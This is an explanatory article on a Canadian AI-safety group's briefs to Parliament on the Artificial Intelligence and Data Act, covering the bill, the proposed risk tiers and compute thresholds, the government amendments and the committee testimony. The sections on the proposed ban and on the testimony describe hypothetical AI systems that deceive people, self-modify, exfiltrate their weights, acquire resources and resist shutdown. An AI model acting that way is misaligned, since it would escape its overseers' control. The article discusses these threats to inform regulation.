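# AI Governance and Safety Canada's Brief to Parliament on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

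## What was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and who asked Parliament to change it?

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law on artificial intelligence in the private sector. The federal government introduced it in June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27. It never became law because the bill was still before a House of Commons committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. In November 2023, during the committee's hearings, a small non-profit called AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada) submitted a 22-page brief asking members to rewrite AIDA. The group wanted the Act to address frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and the catastrophes those systems might cause. Many of its complaints stem from choices the government made in the 2022 text.

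### An AI law inside a privacy bill

François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. Two of its three statutes were about privacy. As Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022) explain in the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act would have replaced the federal rules on how companies handle personal information, and the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act would have created a tribunal to hear appeals and impose penalties. Both came, with some changes, from a 2020 bill that died when Parliament was dissolved in 2021, while the third statute, AIDA, was new.

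The Act defined an AI system broadly, as any technological system that works at least partly on its own, uses machine learning or a comparable technique to process "data related to human activities", and produces content, predictions, advice or decisions. *Comparison of key provisions in Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, by the lawyers Hearn and Young (2022), reproduces the wording and compares the Act's clauses with the European Union's draft AI law. The definition covers both chatbots and credit-scoring programs. Its main limit is the phrase about human activities, which, read strictly, might have excluded a model that works only on protein structures, for example.

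"Harm" was much narrower, covering only injury to an individual's body or mind, damage to their property, or their economic loss. The Act also dealt with "biased output", which meant unjustified adverse treatment of a person on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex. Neither term clearly covered damage to an election or a banking system. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics at the University of Toronto, argued to the committee in January 2024 that the bill focused on individual harms and neglected financial instability, election interference and threats to national security (*Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology*, openparliament.ca).

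The government gave a partial answer in a companion document to the bill, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that wrote AIDA. The document, which the archive AGORA holds as *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, states that harm might fall on individuals separately or across whole groups, and that its spread would add to its severity. That works for an injury many people suffer at once, but less well for harm to an institution.

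### The duties, and the missing definition

Most of AIDA's duties applied only to a "high-impact system", and the bill defined this as a system meeting criteria that regulations would establish. The cabinet would write those regulations after Parliament had passed the Act. ISED defended the arrangement in the companion document on the grounds that regulations could be more precise, could track foreign rules and could change as the technology did. It named factors that officials would weigh, among them the severity of possible harm, the scale of use, whether people could realistically opt out, and how well another law already covered the risk. It also gave examples of systems that interested the government:

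- software that screens people for jobs, credit or other services
- biometric systems that identify people or infer things about them
- recommendation systems that influence behaviour on a large scale
- systems critical to health and safety, such as self-driving cars and medical triage

ISED only briefly discussed general-purpose systems, which can be used for many different tasks. Their developers would need to document and address risks of bias or harmful content.

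The regulations were to take about two years: six months of consultation, twelve of drafting, three of consultation on the draft, and three more before the regulations took effect. AIDA would therefore have come into force no sooner than 2025, and Members of Parliament were voting on it without yet knowing how far it would reach.

Under the sections that Charland and colleagues summarise, a company selling hiring software, for example, would first assess for itself whether the product was high-impact. If it was, the company would have to establish measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output, then monitor whether people followed the measures and whether the measures worked. It would have to keep general records of these steps, including its reasons for classifying the system as it did, and publish a plain-language description of the system's intended use, kinds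 of output and mitigation measures on a public website. It would also have to notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of the system caused, or was likely to cause, "material harm", a term the bill also left to regulations to define. A separate duty covered anonymized data, whatever the impact of the system.

ISED expected companies to have safeguards in place before releasing a system, but AIDA did not require them to get approval first. AIDA also did not ban any class of system as too dangerous, and Hearn and Young point out that the European draft did include bans. The European bans at that time covered practices such as social scoring and subliminal manipulation, so they were not a model for banning a system for its potential capabilities.

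### What fell outside the Act

AIDA regulated AI only in the course of international and interprovincial trade and commerce. It did not apply to federal government institutions. It also exempted any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the Minister of National Defence, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. The cabinet could extend this exemption to other federal or provincial bodies by regulation. The Act would therefore not have covered a private contractor building a system under the defence minister's direction.

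An example in ISED's companion document shows another gap. A university researcher publishes a new model that others can use to develop AI systems. The researcher has no duties under AIDA, because the publication is not a commercial activity and a model alone is not a complete AI system. Firm A then trains the model on its own data and sells the result as a high-impact system, so it must meet the requirements for developing a system and making it available. Firm B buys and runs the system, and is responsible for how it does so.

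This division of responsibility is sensible for hiring software, where the danger comes mostly from how it is used, but harder to defend if the concern is the model itself. ISED said that distributing open-source models would not trigger the duties that came with making a system available, but releasing a fully working high-impact system would, even if it was free. AIGS Canada later asked the committee to close gaps that included standalone models and open-source releases.

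### A law in the minister's hands

According to Charland and colleagues, the minister responsible for AIDA could have demanded a company's records, ordered an audit at the company's expense where there were reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, and required changes in response to the audit. If a high-impact system posed "a serious risk of imminent harm", the minister could have ordered those responsible to stop using it or making it available. The Federal Court could have enforced such orders.

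A company that broke its duties faced fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. The bill also allowed for administrative penalties, which a regulator can impose without a trial, but these required separate regulations. ISED planned to spend the first years on education and voluntary compliance.

The Act would also have created three criminal offences separate from this scheme. The first was possessing personal information for use in an AI system while knowing or believing that it came from an offence, such as a data breach. The second was making a system available while knowing, or being reckless about whether, it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial property damage, if the harm then occurred. The third was making a system available with intent to defraud the public and cause an individual substantial economic loss,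 if the loss then occurred. Companies risked fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, and individuals up to five years less a day in prison. Because the second and third offences required actual harm, prosecutors could have used them only after the harm was done. The threat of prison may deter fraud, but it does little to prevent a national-scale accident.

The bill also provided for an AI and Data Commissioner, who would not be an independent regulator. The minister "may designate" a senior official to the post, and the Commissioner would hold only the powers the minister chose to delegate, which could never include making regulations. ISED argued that enforcement decisions in a young and fast-moving field affect policy, so the minister should oversee both in the early years. The drawback is that the same department is also responsible for promoting Canadian industry. The minister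 could refer a case for prosecution, but the Public Prosecution Service of Canada would decide whether to proceed.

### From the House to the committee

The Commons debated the bill at second reading, when members vote on a bill's principle, on six days between November 2022 and April 2023. On 24 April 2023, the Speaker put AIDA to a separate vote. It passed by 203 to 112, and the privacy parts passed by 205 to 109, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*. The bill then went to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU), which first met on it on 26 September 2023.

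A committee is a small group of MPs who study a bill in more detail than the full House can. The House of Commons' *Guide for submitting briefs to House of Commons Committees* says that committees regularly invite citizens, experts, organizations, officials and ministers to give evidence. A brief is the written form of that evidence, and it becomes a public document. It has no formal force because only MPs can propose amendments. Whoever submits a brief has to persuade at least one member to propose a change, and a majority to vote for it, before the committee returns the bill to the House. A brief can also influence a bill indirectly, by supplying questions for other witnesses or arguments that the minister's officials feel obliged to answer.

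### AIGS Canada

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the group's founder and executive director, is a former engineer, filmmaker and climate advocate, according to his speaker biography from the FWD50 conference. He tells the group's history in *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, gave him a one-year grant to connect Canadians who worried about artificial general intelligence. Mario Gibney, who had started an AI safety meetup in Toronto, became his co-founder.

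The two then decided to try to influence the federal government directly, which ruled out the usual funders of AI safety work. Most of those funders were American, so their money could have looked like foreign interference, and as charities they could not pay for political activity. The founders instead asked about 50 people in their own community for money, and incorporated the group on 4 April 2023. In their launch announcement, Tessari L'Allié and Gibney (2023) called it the first organization in the country dedicated to the safe development of advanced AI, and said it would lobby government while building its membership. AIGS Canada describes itself in *Who we are* as nonpartisan and funded by individual Canadian donors. Its stated mission is to "catalyse Canada's leadership in AI governance and safety".

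The group was very small. In the summer of 2023, talks with two large donors came to nothing, the group let its contractors go, and Gibney stepped back. That left a volunteer board and Tessari L'Allié, who worked full time without pay and went into debt. The first brief dates from this period. Money stayed short afterwards. By his account, revenue was about C$40,000 in 2024 and C$80,000 in 2025, with C$150,000 received or pledged in 2026. His post is also an appeal for donations, so he had a reason to dwell on hardship. Still, a reader who had come across the group's work while working for a Canadian senator commented that they had assumed the group was bigger.

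On 18 October 2023, about two weeks before the brief, AIGS Canada published a white paper, *Governing AI: A Plan for Canada*. The paper called on the federal government to set up a central AI agency, invest in research on AI governance and safety, champion global talks, hold a national conversation about AI, and legislate. Tessari L'Allié summarised it in his opening statement to the committee, which AIGS Canada published under the headline "Canada's on us". He called legislation "essential", but the group never presented it as sufficient. Its first brief notes that no country can guarantee its citizens' safety by its own laws, because AI is software and crosses borders easily.

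That outlook shaped the request to INDU. In the letter that accompanied the first brief, Tessari L'Allié (2023) told the committee's chair, Joël Lightbound, that the group would set out what protecting Canadians would require and then work with members on the compromises. He would have preferred to split AIDA from the bill and reintroduce it after long consultation, if there had been time. But he wrote that AI was advancing too quickly and already doing harm, and that Canadians "do not have that luxury" (translated from Parliament's French version). He urged members to rewrite the Act rather than abandon it.

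AIGS Canada put its case to the committee three times:

- 3 November 2023: the first brief. In its announcement, *AIGS submits comprehensive Bill C-27 recommendations*, AIGS Canada called it the most comprehensive and forward-looking brief on AIDA that the committee had so far received. The group held back its proposed legal wording until the government's own amendments were public.
- 29 January 2024: oral testimony. Tessari L'Allié had five minutes for an opening statement, on a panel that included Hadfield, two people from the AI industry and the Canadian Red Cross.
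- 1 March 2024: the second brief, a response to the amendments whose full text the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) had sent to the committee on 28 November.

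## What did the first brief propose for frontier and catastrophic risks?

The first brief opened by arguing that the government had written AIDA for an earlier kind of AI. Tessari L'Allié divided AI into three stages. Single-purpose tools, such as facial recognition and hiring algorithms, spread from about 2010, and large models that write text or generate images followed from about 2020. The third stage would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at every task, and whatever came after it. He put question marks beside his dates for AGI, 2025 and 2035, and noted that expert estimates ran past 2060.

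A table in the brief shows how well AIDA would handle each stage. The Act suited single-purpose tools and would have governed many of their harms, such as biased decisions. Amendments that the minister had recently announced might let it handle some of the harms of large models, including mass disinformation. The Act would fail at the third stage, where Tessari L'Allié expected systems that deceive people, extreme concentration of power in AI laboratories, and catastrophic accidents. Nobody knew how long governments had to prepare, because it was unclear how many technical breakthroughs AGI still required and whether progress would stay exponential.

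He had told the committee's chair that there was no time to split AIDA from the bill and start again. The brief also argues against starting again because Canada had no good foreign law to wait for. The European Union's draft AI Act predated general-purpose systems and tried to list every use that needed regulation. In the United States, a Senate framework from Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had useful ideas on licensing but was otherwise incomplete. Canada's sector laws would not be enough either, because a general-purpose system works in many sectors at once.

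### Four tiers of risk

The group proposed four tiers in place of AIDA's single class of high-impact systems. Parliament would write basic definitions into the Act, and regulators could add criteria later.

| Tier | Definition | Example in the brief | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable-risk | Has a listed dangerous capability, took more than 10^25 operations to train, or meets criteria in regulations | AI able to design weapons of mass destruction | Moratorium with case-by-case exceptions; criminal liability for possession |
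| High-risk general-purpose | Can deceive people or assist crime, reaches set test scores, took more than 10^24 operations, or meets criteria in regulations | Chatbots able to write malware or push users to suicide | Licences, audits, incident reports, security and safety standards, public consultation |
| High-risk single-purpose | Has a limited set of uses that existing sector laws do not cover | Algorithms for decisions on jobs or justice | AIDA's duties for high-impact systems, as amended |
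| Moderate- or low-risk | Everything else | Netflix recommendations | Exempt by default |

The bottom row would have exempted most AI in Canada from the Act. The group wanted a law stricter than the government's for AI in the top row and more lenient for AI in the bottom row.

### The ban

The top tier was for capabilities that, in the group's view, nobody yet knew how to make safe. A system would fall into it if it could do any of the following:

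- design weapons of mass destruction, or otherwise give people the means to make them
- direct lethal weapons autonomously, unless the Minister of National Defence controlled them
- modify itself without being asked, or drive repeated improvement in another model
- copy itself, or move its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to servers outside its owner's control
- acquire money, computing power or other resources without instructions
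- actively deceive people
- avoid or block attempts to shut it down

Most of these describe a loss of control over the system itself. In Tessari L'Allié's example of self-modification, someone asks a system to cure a disease, and it rewrites its own weights to become far more capable because this helps it reach the goal. Safety mechanisms that worked on the original might fail on the new version. He reasoned similarly that a system with a goal has an incentive to avoid being shut down, because shutdown would stop it from reaching that goal.

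Some of the definitions would have been hard to use in court. The brief defined "active deception" as lying to or manipulating people, in pursuit of a goal, so that they act against their own interests or society's. Unintentionally giving a user false information was "passive" deception, which the brief placed one tier lower. A prosecutor would have had to show what goal a system was pursuing when it produced a falsehood. The self-modification clause was also very broad. It covered powerful tools for improving other models, which, read literally, might include a coding assistant that helps engineers train the next model.

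Training compute, the total number of computing operations used to train a model, is easier to apply because a developer can estimate it before knowing what the model will be able to do. The group set the threshold at 10^25 operations because, it argued, nobody could reliably predict the capabilities of larger systems. It wanted the count to be cumulative, so anything built on a model above the threshold would also be above it.

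The moratorium would have covered possessing or trying to possess such a system. A new commission could lift it for a particular system only when safety and public benefit were certain "beyond all reasonable doubt" (translated), the standard for a criminal conviction. It is hard to see how a developer could meet that standard for a system with open-ended uses.

Possessing a banned system would also have been a crime. Tessari L'Allié argued that AIDA's own offence, which required actual harm, effectively encouraged private development of such systems. He doubted that fines would deter companies with billions of dollars at stake. The brief does not define possession. The ban would clearly cover a company that stored a banned model's weights in Toronto, but it is unclear whether it would cover a customer who used a model hosted on a server abroad.

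### Licences for general-purpose systems

The second tier was meant for the chatbots of 2023 and their near successors. Developers would need a licence, which the group described as a simple online application that would tell the regulator who was building these systems and what the systems could do. Developers' duties would begin at the planning stage, before training, and they would have to watch for unacceptable capabilities during the training run.

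Auditors would have to try hard to make a system fail, because a checklist cannot find capabilities that nobody anticipated. The group also proposed incident reporting, modelled on aviation, where it has helped keep aircraft safe. It wanted strong cybersecurity, since anyone who steals a model's weights gets the result of all its training. Developers would have to consult the public before releasing a system. Tessari L'Allié argued that no other industry is allowed to disrupt people's lives on this scale without their consent.

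The brief also proposed requiring owners and suppliers of AI hardware to know their customers and report their computing capacity. Large training runs need many chips, so a government that knows where the chips are has some chance of stopping a dangerous run in time. The brief would make it a crime to break the licensing rules, for example by distributing a model's source code or weights.

### Two models against the lines

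OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, its leading model when the group wrote the brief. The research organisation Epoch AI gives a low-precision estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations, based on the training hardware and training time. Tessari L'Allié had told the committee that training runs above 10^25 operations would be, roughly, those larger than GPT-4's. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-4's training used about twice the limit, and his moratorium would have banned a product that Canadians were already using.

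He evidently did not intend this. When explaining the second tier, he warned that political parties could combine GPT-4 with a voice generator and voter data to automate millions of persuasive phone calls, so he thought GPT-4 should be licensed. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have served his purpose better.

GPT-4 would also have qualified for the second tier on test scores. The group suggested that regulators treat a score of 70% or more on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, as a sign of high risk. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% and the older GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. The 10^24 threshold was also meant to start at about the level of GPT-3.5.

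The brief's lower compute line would have missed Soofi S, a small model from 2026. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a German consortium trained it on about 26.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It has 31.6 billion parameters but uses only 3.2 billion of them for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or about 5 × 10^23 in total, which is half the lower compute line. Yet on combined English and German benchmarks, Soofi S matches models that use 14 to 27 billion parameters for every token. Only the other criteria, on test scores and on what a system can do, could have brought it into the tier.

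Whether Soofi S would have needed a licence depends on whether meeting one criterion was enough. The brief doesn't say, and its lists join the main criteria with neither "and" nor "or", but "or" is the better reading. One item is "other criteria" that regulations would define later, so if a system had to meet every item, both tiers would have stayed empty until someone wrote the regulations. The compute threshold was also meant to catch models whose capabilities were still unknown, which makes little sense unless it was enough by itself.

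On that reading, the second tier would include any general-purpose system that can pass for a human in conversation, however small. The consortium behind Soofi S planned to publish the model's weights for anyone to use, and a Canadian who reposted them without a licence could have faced criminal charges.

### The same number in Europe

About a month after the group submitted its brief, the EU reached a political agreement that also used a threshold of 10^25 operations, but with very different consequences. The final AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can sell the model while doing this, and can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

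These duties resemble the group's second tier, which began at a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI estimates, again with low precision, that training Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, took 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The EU's rule requires extra paperwork and testing for a model of that size, while the group's proposal would have made it a crime to hold a copy in Canada until the commission made an exception.

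### Should the lines fall or rise?

Tessari L'Allié expected that as algorithms improved, developers would need less compute to reach a given capability, so more and more dangerous systems would fall below any fixed compute threshold. He proposed that regulators keep lowering the thresholds, but conceded that the clause would become useless once an ordinary personal computer could train an unacceptable-risk system.

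The number of models is a consideration on the other side. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25. It leaves out the many variants that other developers build from them, which the group's rule would have counted. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 models above 10^26, ten times the group's upper threshold, by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The report concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. Large runs are also becoming routine. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single site could complete that many each month.

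Compute is an imperfect guide to capability. OpenAI's GPT-5 was stronger than GPT-4.5, but its final training run was smaller, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Compute is also hard for outsiders to measure when developers keep the details private. When Epoch AI tested a method of estimating it from test scores on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator with access to company records would measure compute more accurately, which is one argument for the group's licensing scheme.

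Lowering the compute thresholds makes sense if a given level of capability stays dangerous, but the group justified the 10^25 threshold by arguing that nobody could predict what larger models would do. That was a fair description of 2023. Since then, developers have trained and sold dozens of models above that threshold, and regulators can examine what those models do. By the group's own reasoning, this experience supports raising the upper threshold and relying more on capability tests. Compute would still be useful as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

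### Closing the gaps

The tiers would have achieved little if the most dangerous systems fell outside the Act, so the group asked for changes to its scope.

- **Stand-alone models.** Tessari L'Allié compared AIDA's exemption for these to a law on computers that exempts any computer without a screen and keyboard. A beginner can put a model to use with a few minutes of instruction.
- **Open source.** The Act's basis in interprovincial and international trade left out models that people share without charge. The group feared that such models might eventually help someone to build weapons of mass destruction.
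- **Research and development.** Dangerous capabilities can appear during training, long before there is a product to regulate, and someone can steal the model at that point.
- **Political parties.** Automated persuasion of voters could undermine the fairness of elections, and parties are not commercial bodies.
- **Government.** Departments, security agencies and their contractors would have to obey the moratorium and the licensing rules. The exception for weapons under the defence minister's control would remain, because the group preferred to leave military use to arms control treaties and other laws.

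The brief also proposed a new preamble stating that AI might soon exceed human abilities in every field and create unprecedented risks, "including a global catastrophe" (translated). A preamble imposes no duties, but courts use it to interpret an act. This one would have helped the government defend strict rules against a claim that Parliament had only biased algorithms in mind.

### A regulator like the nuclear one

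Tessari L'Allié did not think AIDA's proposed AI and Data Commissioner could do all this. He asked for a permanent Canadian AI safety and ethics commission with at least 50 staff and the power to issue orders and make regulations. It would license systems, investigate incidents, approve safety standards, and help other departments regulate AI in their own sectors.

His model was the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which he considered the closest existing example of a public body that manages risks on such a scale. The comparison has limits, because nuclear regulators deal with a modest number of known sites and with material that is hard to make and possible to track, while anyone can copy a trained model in minutes. The nearest thing to uranium in AI is the supply of advanced chips, so the proposed duties on hardware owners are more important to the scheme than their few lines in the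 brief suggest. Fifty people is also a small staff for so many tasks, even as a minimum, given that the nuclear regulator employs hundreds.

The group proposed placing the commission within ISED. It acknowledged a conflict of interest with the department's role in promoting industry, but considered ISED the best option because no other department had such close ties to the technology sector. It thought an office answering directly to Parliament would find it harder to coordinate with the rest of government. To protect the commission's independence, the cabinet would appoint its leaders for their expertise, and they would include people from bodies such as Public Safety Canada and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner.

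The proposed commission also faced a procedural obstacle, because a House of Commons committee cannot add new public spending to a bill without a royal recommendation, which only the government can provide. The group therefore needed the minister's support, since persuading opposition members would not have been enough.

### Could Ottawa regulate all of this?

Canada's constitution divides powers between the federal Parliament and the provinces, and much of business regulation is provincial. To extend AIDA beyond interprovincial and international trade, the group needed another legal basis and relied on Parliament's power over matters of national concern. Tessari L'Allié argued that advanced AI qualified because it did not exist at Confederation in 1867 and because nobody could solve the problem without national action, since Canadians could not count on ten provinces and three territories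 to coordinate quickly enough.

The Supreme Court of Canada restated the test in 2021, when it upheld the federal carbon-pricing law by six judges to three in *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act*. The majority gave little weight to whether a matter is historically new and focused on whether it is inherently national, so the first half of the group's argument does little to support its case.

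The second half is much stronger. The court asks whether the provinces, even together, are constitutionally unable to deal with the matter, whether one province's refusal to take part would defeat the scheme elsewhere, and whether that refusal would cause grave harm outside that province. If one province let a company train a system able to design biological weapons, good laws in the other nine would not protect anyone. The nuclear comparison also helps, since the court accepted in 1993, in *Ontario Hydro v. Ontario (Labour Relations Board)*, that atomic energy is a matter of national concern.

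But the carbon law was upheld partly because the majority defined its subject narrowly, as minimum national standards for the price of greenhouse gas emissions. The provinces could still design their own pricing systems as long as these met the standards. The group wanted Ottawa to govern every high-risk model uniformly and centrally, whatever the province, sector or purpose. That would include a hiring algorithm at a shop in Halifax, even though employment there is mostly a provincial matter. A court could well accept a federal ban on the most dangerous systems and licences for training the largest models, but still reject the single-purpose tier on this basis. The ban might not need the national-concern power, because Parliament can also prohibit dangerous conduct under its criminal law power.

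## How far did the government's amendments go, and who disagreed with the brief?

The government announced its main changes to AIDA a month before AIGS Canada submitted its first brief, so the brief cannot have prompted them. Champagne told the committee on 26 September 2023 that he was open to amendments, and on 3 October he sent members an outline. It included a list of high-impact uses, separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, duties for each kind of business in the supply chain, and a clearer role for the AI and Data Commissioner. The law firm Gowling WLG's summary, *Details on proposed amendments Canada's Bill C-27*, also mentions a plan to help Canadians identify AI-generated content.

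The full wording followed on 28 November and was consistent with the outline, according to Fasken's *Bill C-27 federal government releases amendments to Canada's proposed AI law* (2023). It did add some duties, including one that would have required developers of general-purpose systems to have a qualified third party assess their compliance. This resembles the audits in the first brief, but Champagne did not say where the idea came from, and the group was one of many giving views on the bill. Earlier that month the committee had asked for details of more than 300 meetings about the bill, according to a letter from the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023).

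### What the amendments would have changed

The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry proposed to define high-impact systems through a schedule, which is a list attached to an act. It had seven classes of use:

- decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and dismissal
- decisions about who gets a service, at what cost and how soon
- biometric identification, except when people consent to it to prove who they are, and biometric assessment of behaviour or state of mind
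- moderating or ranking content on search engines and social media
- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices that Health Canada already regulates
- decisions by courts and tribunals about individuals
- police work

A system would have been high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell into one of the listed classes. The cabinet could have changed the list by regulation after weighing factors including the severity of possible harms, their effects on human rights and society, and whether other laws already dealt with them. MPs would finally have known roughly what they were voting on. The amendments also broadened the definition of AI by removing the reference to data about human activities, so a model that works only on protein structures would have counted.

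The amendments set separate duties for general-purpose systems. Before first putting one on the market, a developer would have to assess the effects of any reasonably foreseeable use, reduce the risks, test whether the safeguards worked and build in features for human oversight. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the developer would have to make "best efforts" to let the public detect its output, with free software if necessary. The operator would have to keep monitoring the system for risks. If the system caused serious harm, or its safeguards against serious harm proved ineffective, the operator would have to stop it, report to the Commissioner and fix the problem before restarting it.

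These duties improved on the 2022 text but left a gap. Developers would have had to assess "adverse impacts", a broad phrase, but to reduce only the risks of "harm or biased output", and harm still meant injury or loss to an individual. On a strict reading, a developer who found that a chatbot could disrupt an election would have had to record the finding but not necessarily act on it, unless regulations added a further duty. Ignacio Cofone, who teaches AI law at McGill University, asked the committee in February 2024 to extend the definition of harm to cover groups and democracy.

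The supply-chain rules partly closed another gap. A university researcher who published a model would still have been exempt, but a company that built a high-impact product on it would have had to ensure the model itself met the Act's standards, including rules on training data. Businesses that sold models for use in high-impact systems would have had duties too. The minister's guide to the amendments describes these duties as covering harm and bias, but the legal text for models mentions only bias.

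The Commissioner would have taken over investigations from the minister. The Commissioner could have entered a company's premises, copied its data and tested its systems, given reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the rules or was likely to. The minister could have requested an audit, but the Commissioner would have had to refuse without such grounds. But the post would have stayed inside ISED, and the minister would have kept the power to order a company to shut down a system. The minister would also have done the Commissioner's job while the post was vacant.

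The amendments included no ban on dangerous capabilities, no licences and no compute thresholds. Companies would not have had to show compliance during research and development.

### The second brief

AIGS Canada responded on 1 March 2024 with a six-page brief, *Feedback on the Minister's amendments and updated recommendations*. The group praised the amendments as a significant improvement and reduced its requests to five. These requests fill the last column of this table, except in the row on general-purpose systems.

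| Subject | First request | Government text | Remaining request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying systems | Four risk tiers, based partly on capabilities and compute | Seven classes of use, which cabinet could change | Add capabilities to the schedule |
| Scope | Cover government, political parties, open source and research | Systems and models in interprovincial or international trade | End the exemptions for government, national security, parties and open source |
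| General-purpose systems | Licences, audits, security standards and public consultation | Safety duties before and after release; cabinet could add more | None |
| Regulator | A permanent commission able to make regulations | A stronger Commissioner inside ISED; cabinet makes regulations | Let the Commissioner regulate, with parliamentary oversight |
| Supply chain | Duties for hardware owners and suppliers as well as developers | Fixed roles for model developers, suppliers of systems and operators | List the regulated entities in a schedule that can be updated |
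| Responsibility | Criminal penalties, including for possession of a banned system | Written accountability frameworks | Name the person who is legally liable |

The group called the schedule "a very elegant solution" and admitted that it was better than the fixed categories in the first brief, but objected that some capabilities are dangerous whatever a system is for. A model that modifies itself without being asked could belong to no listed class, or could still be in a laboratory with no intended use. This criticism is sound, but adding capabilities to the schedule would not have been enough to cover a model in training. A separate clause limited the Act to systems and models in commercial circulation, so the committee would have had to rewrite that clause too.

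The group acknowledged that the development and misuse of open-source AI are hard to regulate, and proposed using the Act's criminal offences to ban the worst conduct. For liability, it pointed to Quebec's privacy law, which makes the person with the highest authority in an organisation responsible by default and lets that person delegate the role.

The five demands leave out several of the first brief's boldest ideas: the moratorium, the compute thresholds, the test scores and the crime of possession. The group still preferred an independent commission but would give it up if it was too large a change. Duties for hardware owners became something regulators might add later. The group explained that the bill was at a late stage and that it wanted "simple and achievable" edits.

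The group conceded most on general-purpose systems, where it accepted the government's duties as "proportionate and robust" because a catch-all clause would let regulations add licences, consultation or cybersecurity rules. But the cabinet would make those regulations, and the brief describes cabinet approval as too slow and too political for AI. The licensing scheme therefore depended on the group also winning its argument about the Commissioner.

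### Five minutes before the committee

Tessari L'Allié had testified a month earlier, on 29 January. He left the risks of existing systems mostly to other witnesses and concentrated on AI that is smarter than people.

He argued that if a human can design or use a weapon of mass destruction, a smarter system can too, and that in the wrong hands such a system could do unprecedented harm. He also argued that a system smarter than people can, by definition, outcompete them, and that nobody could stop it if accident or poor design led it to treat humans as a threat. He added that research at leading laboratories suggested that sufficiently intelligent systems might behave adversarially by default unless developers took precautions.

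The control argument is missing steps. Better reasoning does not by itself give a system money, machines or access to a power grid, and people might notice a problem while they can still intervene. The first brief made a fuller case by listing the abilities that would make intervention hard.

He also argued that competition would push companies to replace their workers, and eventually their chief executives and boards, with AI. Jean-Denis Garon, a Bloc Québécois MP, replied that people had feared the same of cars and the internet. Citing work led by the economist David Autor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said societies typically adapted over 30 to 40 years. Tessari L'Allié answered that humans had always been able to do something machines could not, and that the nature of the economy would change once this stopped being true. When the Liberal MP Viviane Lapointe asked how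 to manage the change, he said nobody yet knew. He wanted a national conversation, and a law that could slow some capabilities while people worked out what to do.

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 106* (2024) also records the more practical views he gave in answer to other questions. He thought that the regulator might need "dozens, if not hundreds, of staff", and would probably have to be housed in ISED, with an independent parliamentary office monitoring it. He opposed letting the industry regulate itself and supported an automatic review of the Act. Asked about rivals such as China and Russia, he said that China was ahead of Canada on AI regulation because its government feared losing control of what AI systems told people. He was unsure about including social media moderation in the schedule and said that doing so might go too far.

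### The forecasts

Tessari L'Allié told members that many leading experts expected human-level AI "in as little as two to five years". Engineers at the leading laboratories had told his group that there was a 5–10% chance of it arriving in 2024. It did not arrive that year, but the engineers had thought that the most likely outcome, so it is little evidence for or against their judgement.

The longer forecast covers early 2026 to early 2029. As of December 2026, no AI matches people at everything. But AI has advanced quickly since he testified, and about two years remain, so the forecast could still prove right.

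Todd Bailey, who spoke on the same panel, said the experts he knew agreed that "world-ending risk" was perhaps 20 or 30 years away. He was talking about catastrophe, not human-level AI, so both timelines could be right. But if human-level AI comes first, there may be much less than 20 or 30 years to prepare.

### "Fear is not a worthy legislator"

Bailey was general counsel of Scale AI, a Canadian organisation that supports industrial AI projects and is separate from the American company of the same name. He gave the most direct rebuttal of the group's case. He said that AI was "still just math" and that frightened legislators make bad laws. He argued that Parliament could not regulate the unknown, that vague rules would drive Canadian companies abroad, and that existing laws applied to AI. He wanted AIDA split from the privacy bill and studied properly, and complained that AI businesses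 had made up only 5% of the committee's witnesses.

His answers to questions were more moderate. He rejected self-regulation, said AIDA should go forward, and wanted the government to set up a commissioner's office quickly, mainly to coordinate other departments. He disagreed with Tessari L'Allié about what to regulate and when.

The argument that existing law governs AI works for familiar harms such as discrimination by an employer, which breaks human rights law whether or not a computer made the decision. It works less well for a catastrophe, because a court cannot compensate for one afterwards and few existing laws require developers to check for dangerous capabilities before release. Catherine Gribbin of the Canadian Red Cross agreed with Bailey that existing law governs AI, including in war, but wanted the bill to make this explicit. She worried that AIDA's exemptions for defence and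 intelligence bodies created legal uncertainty.

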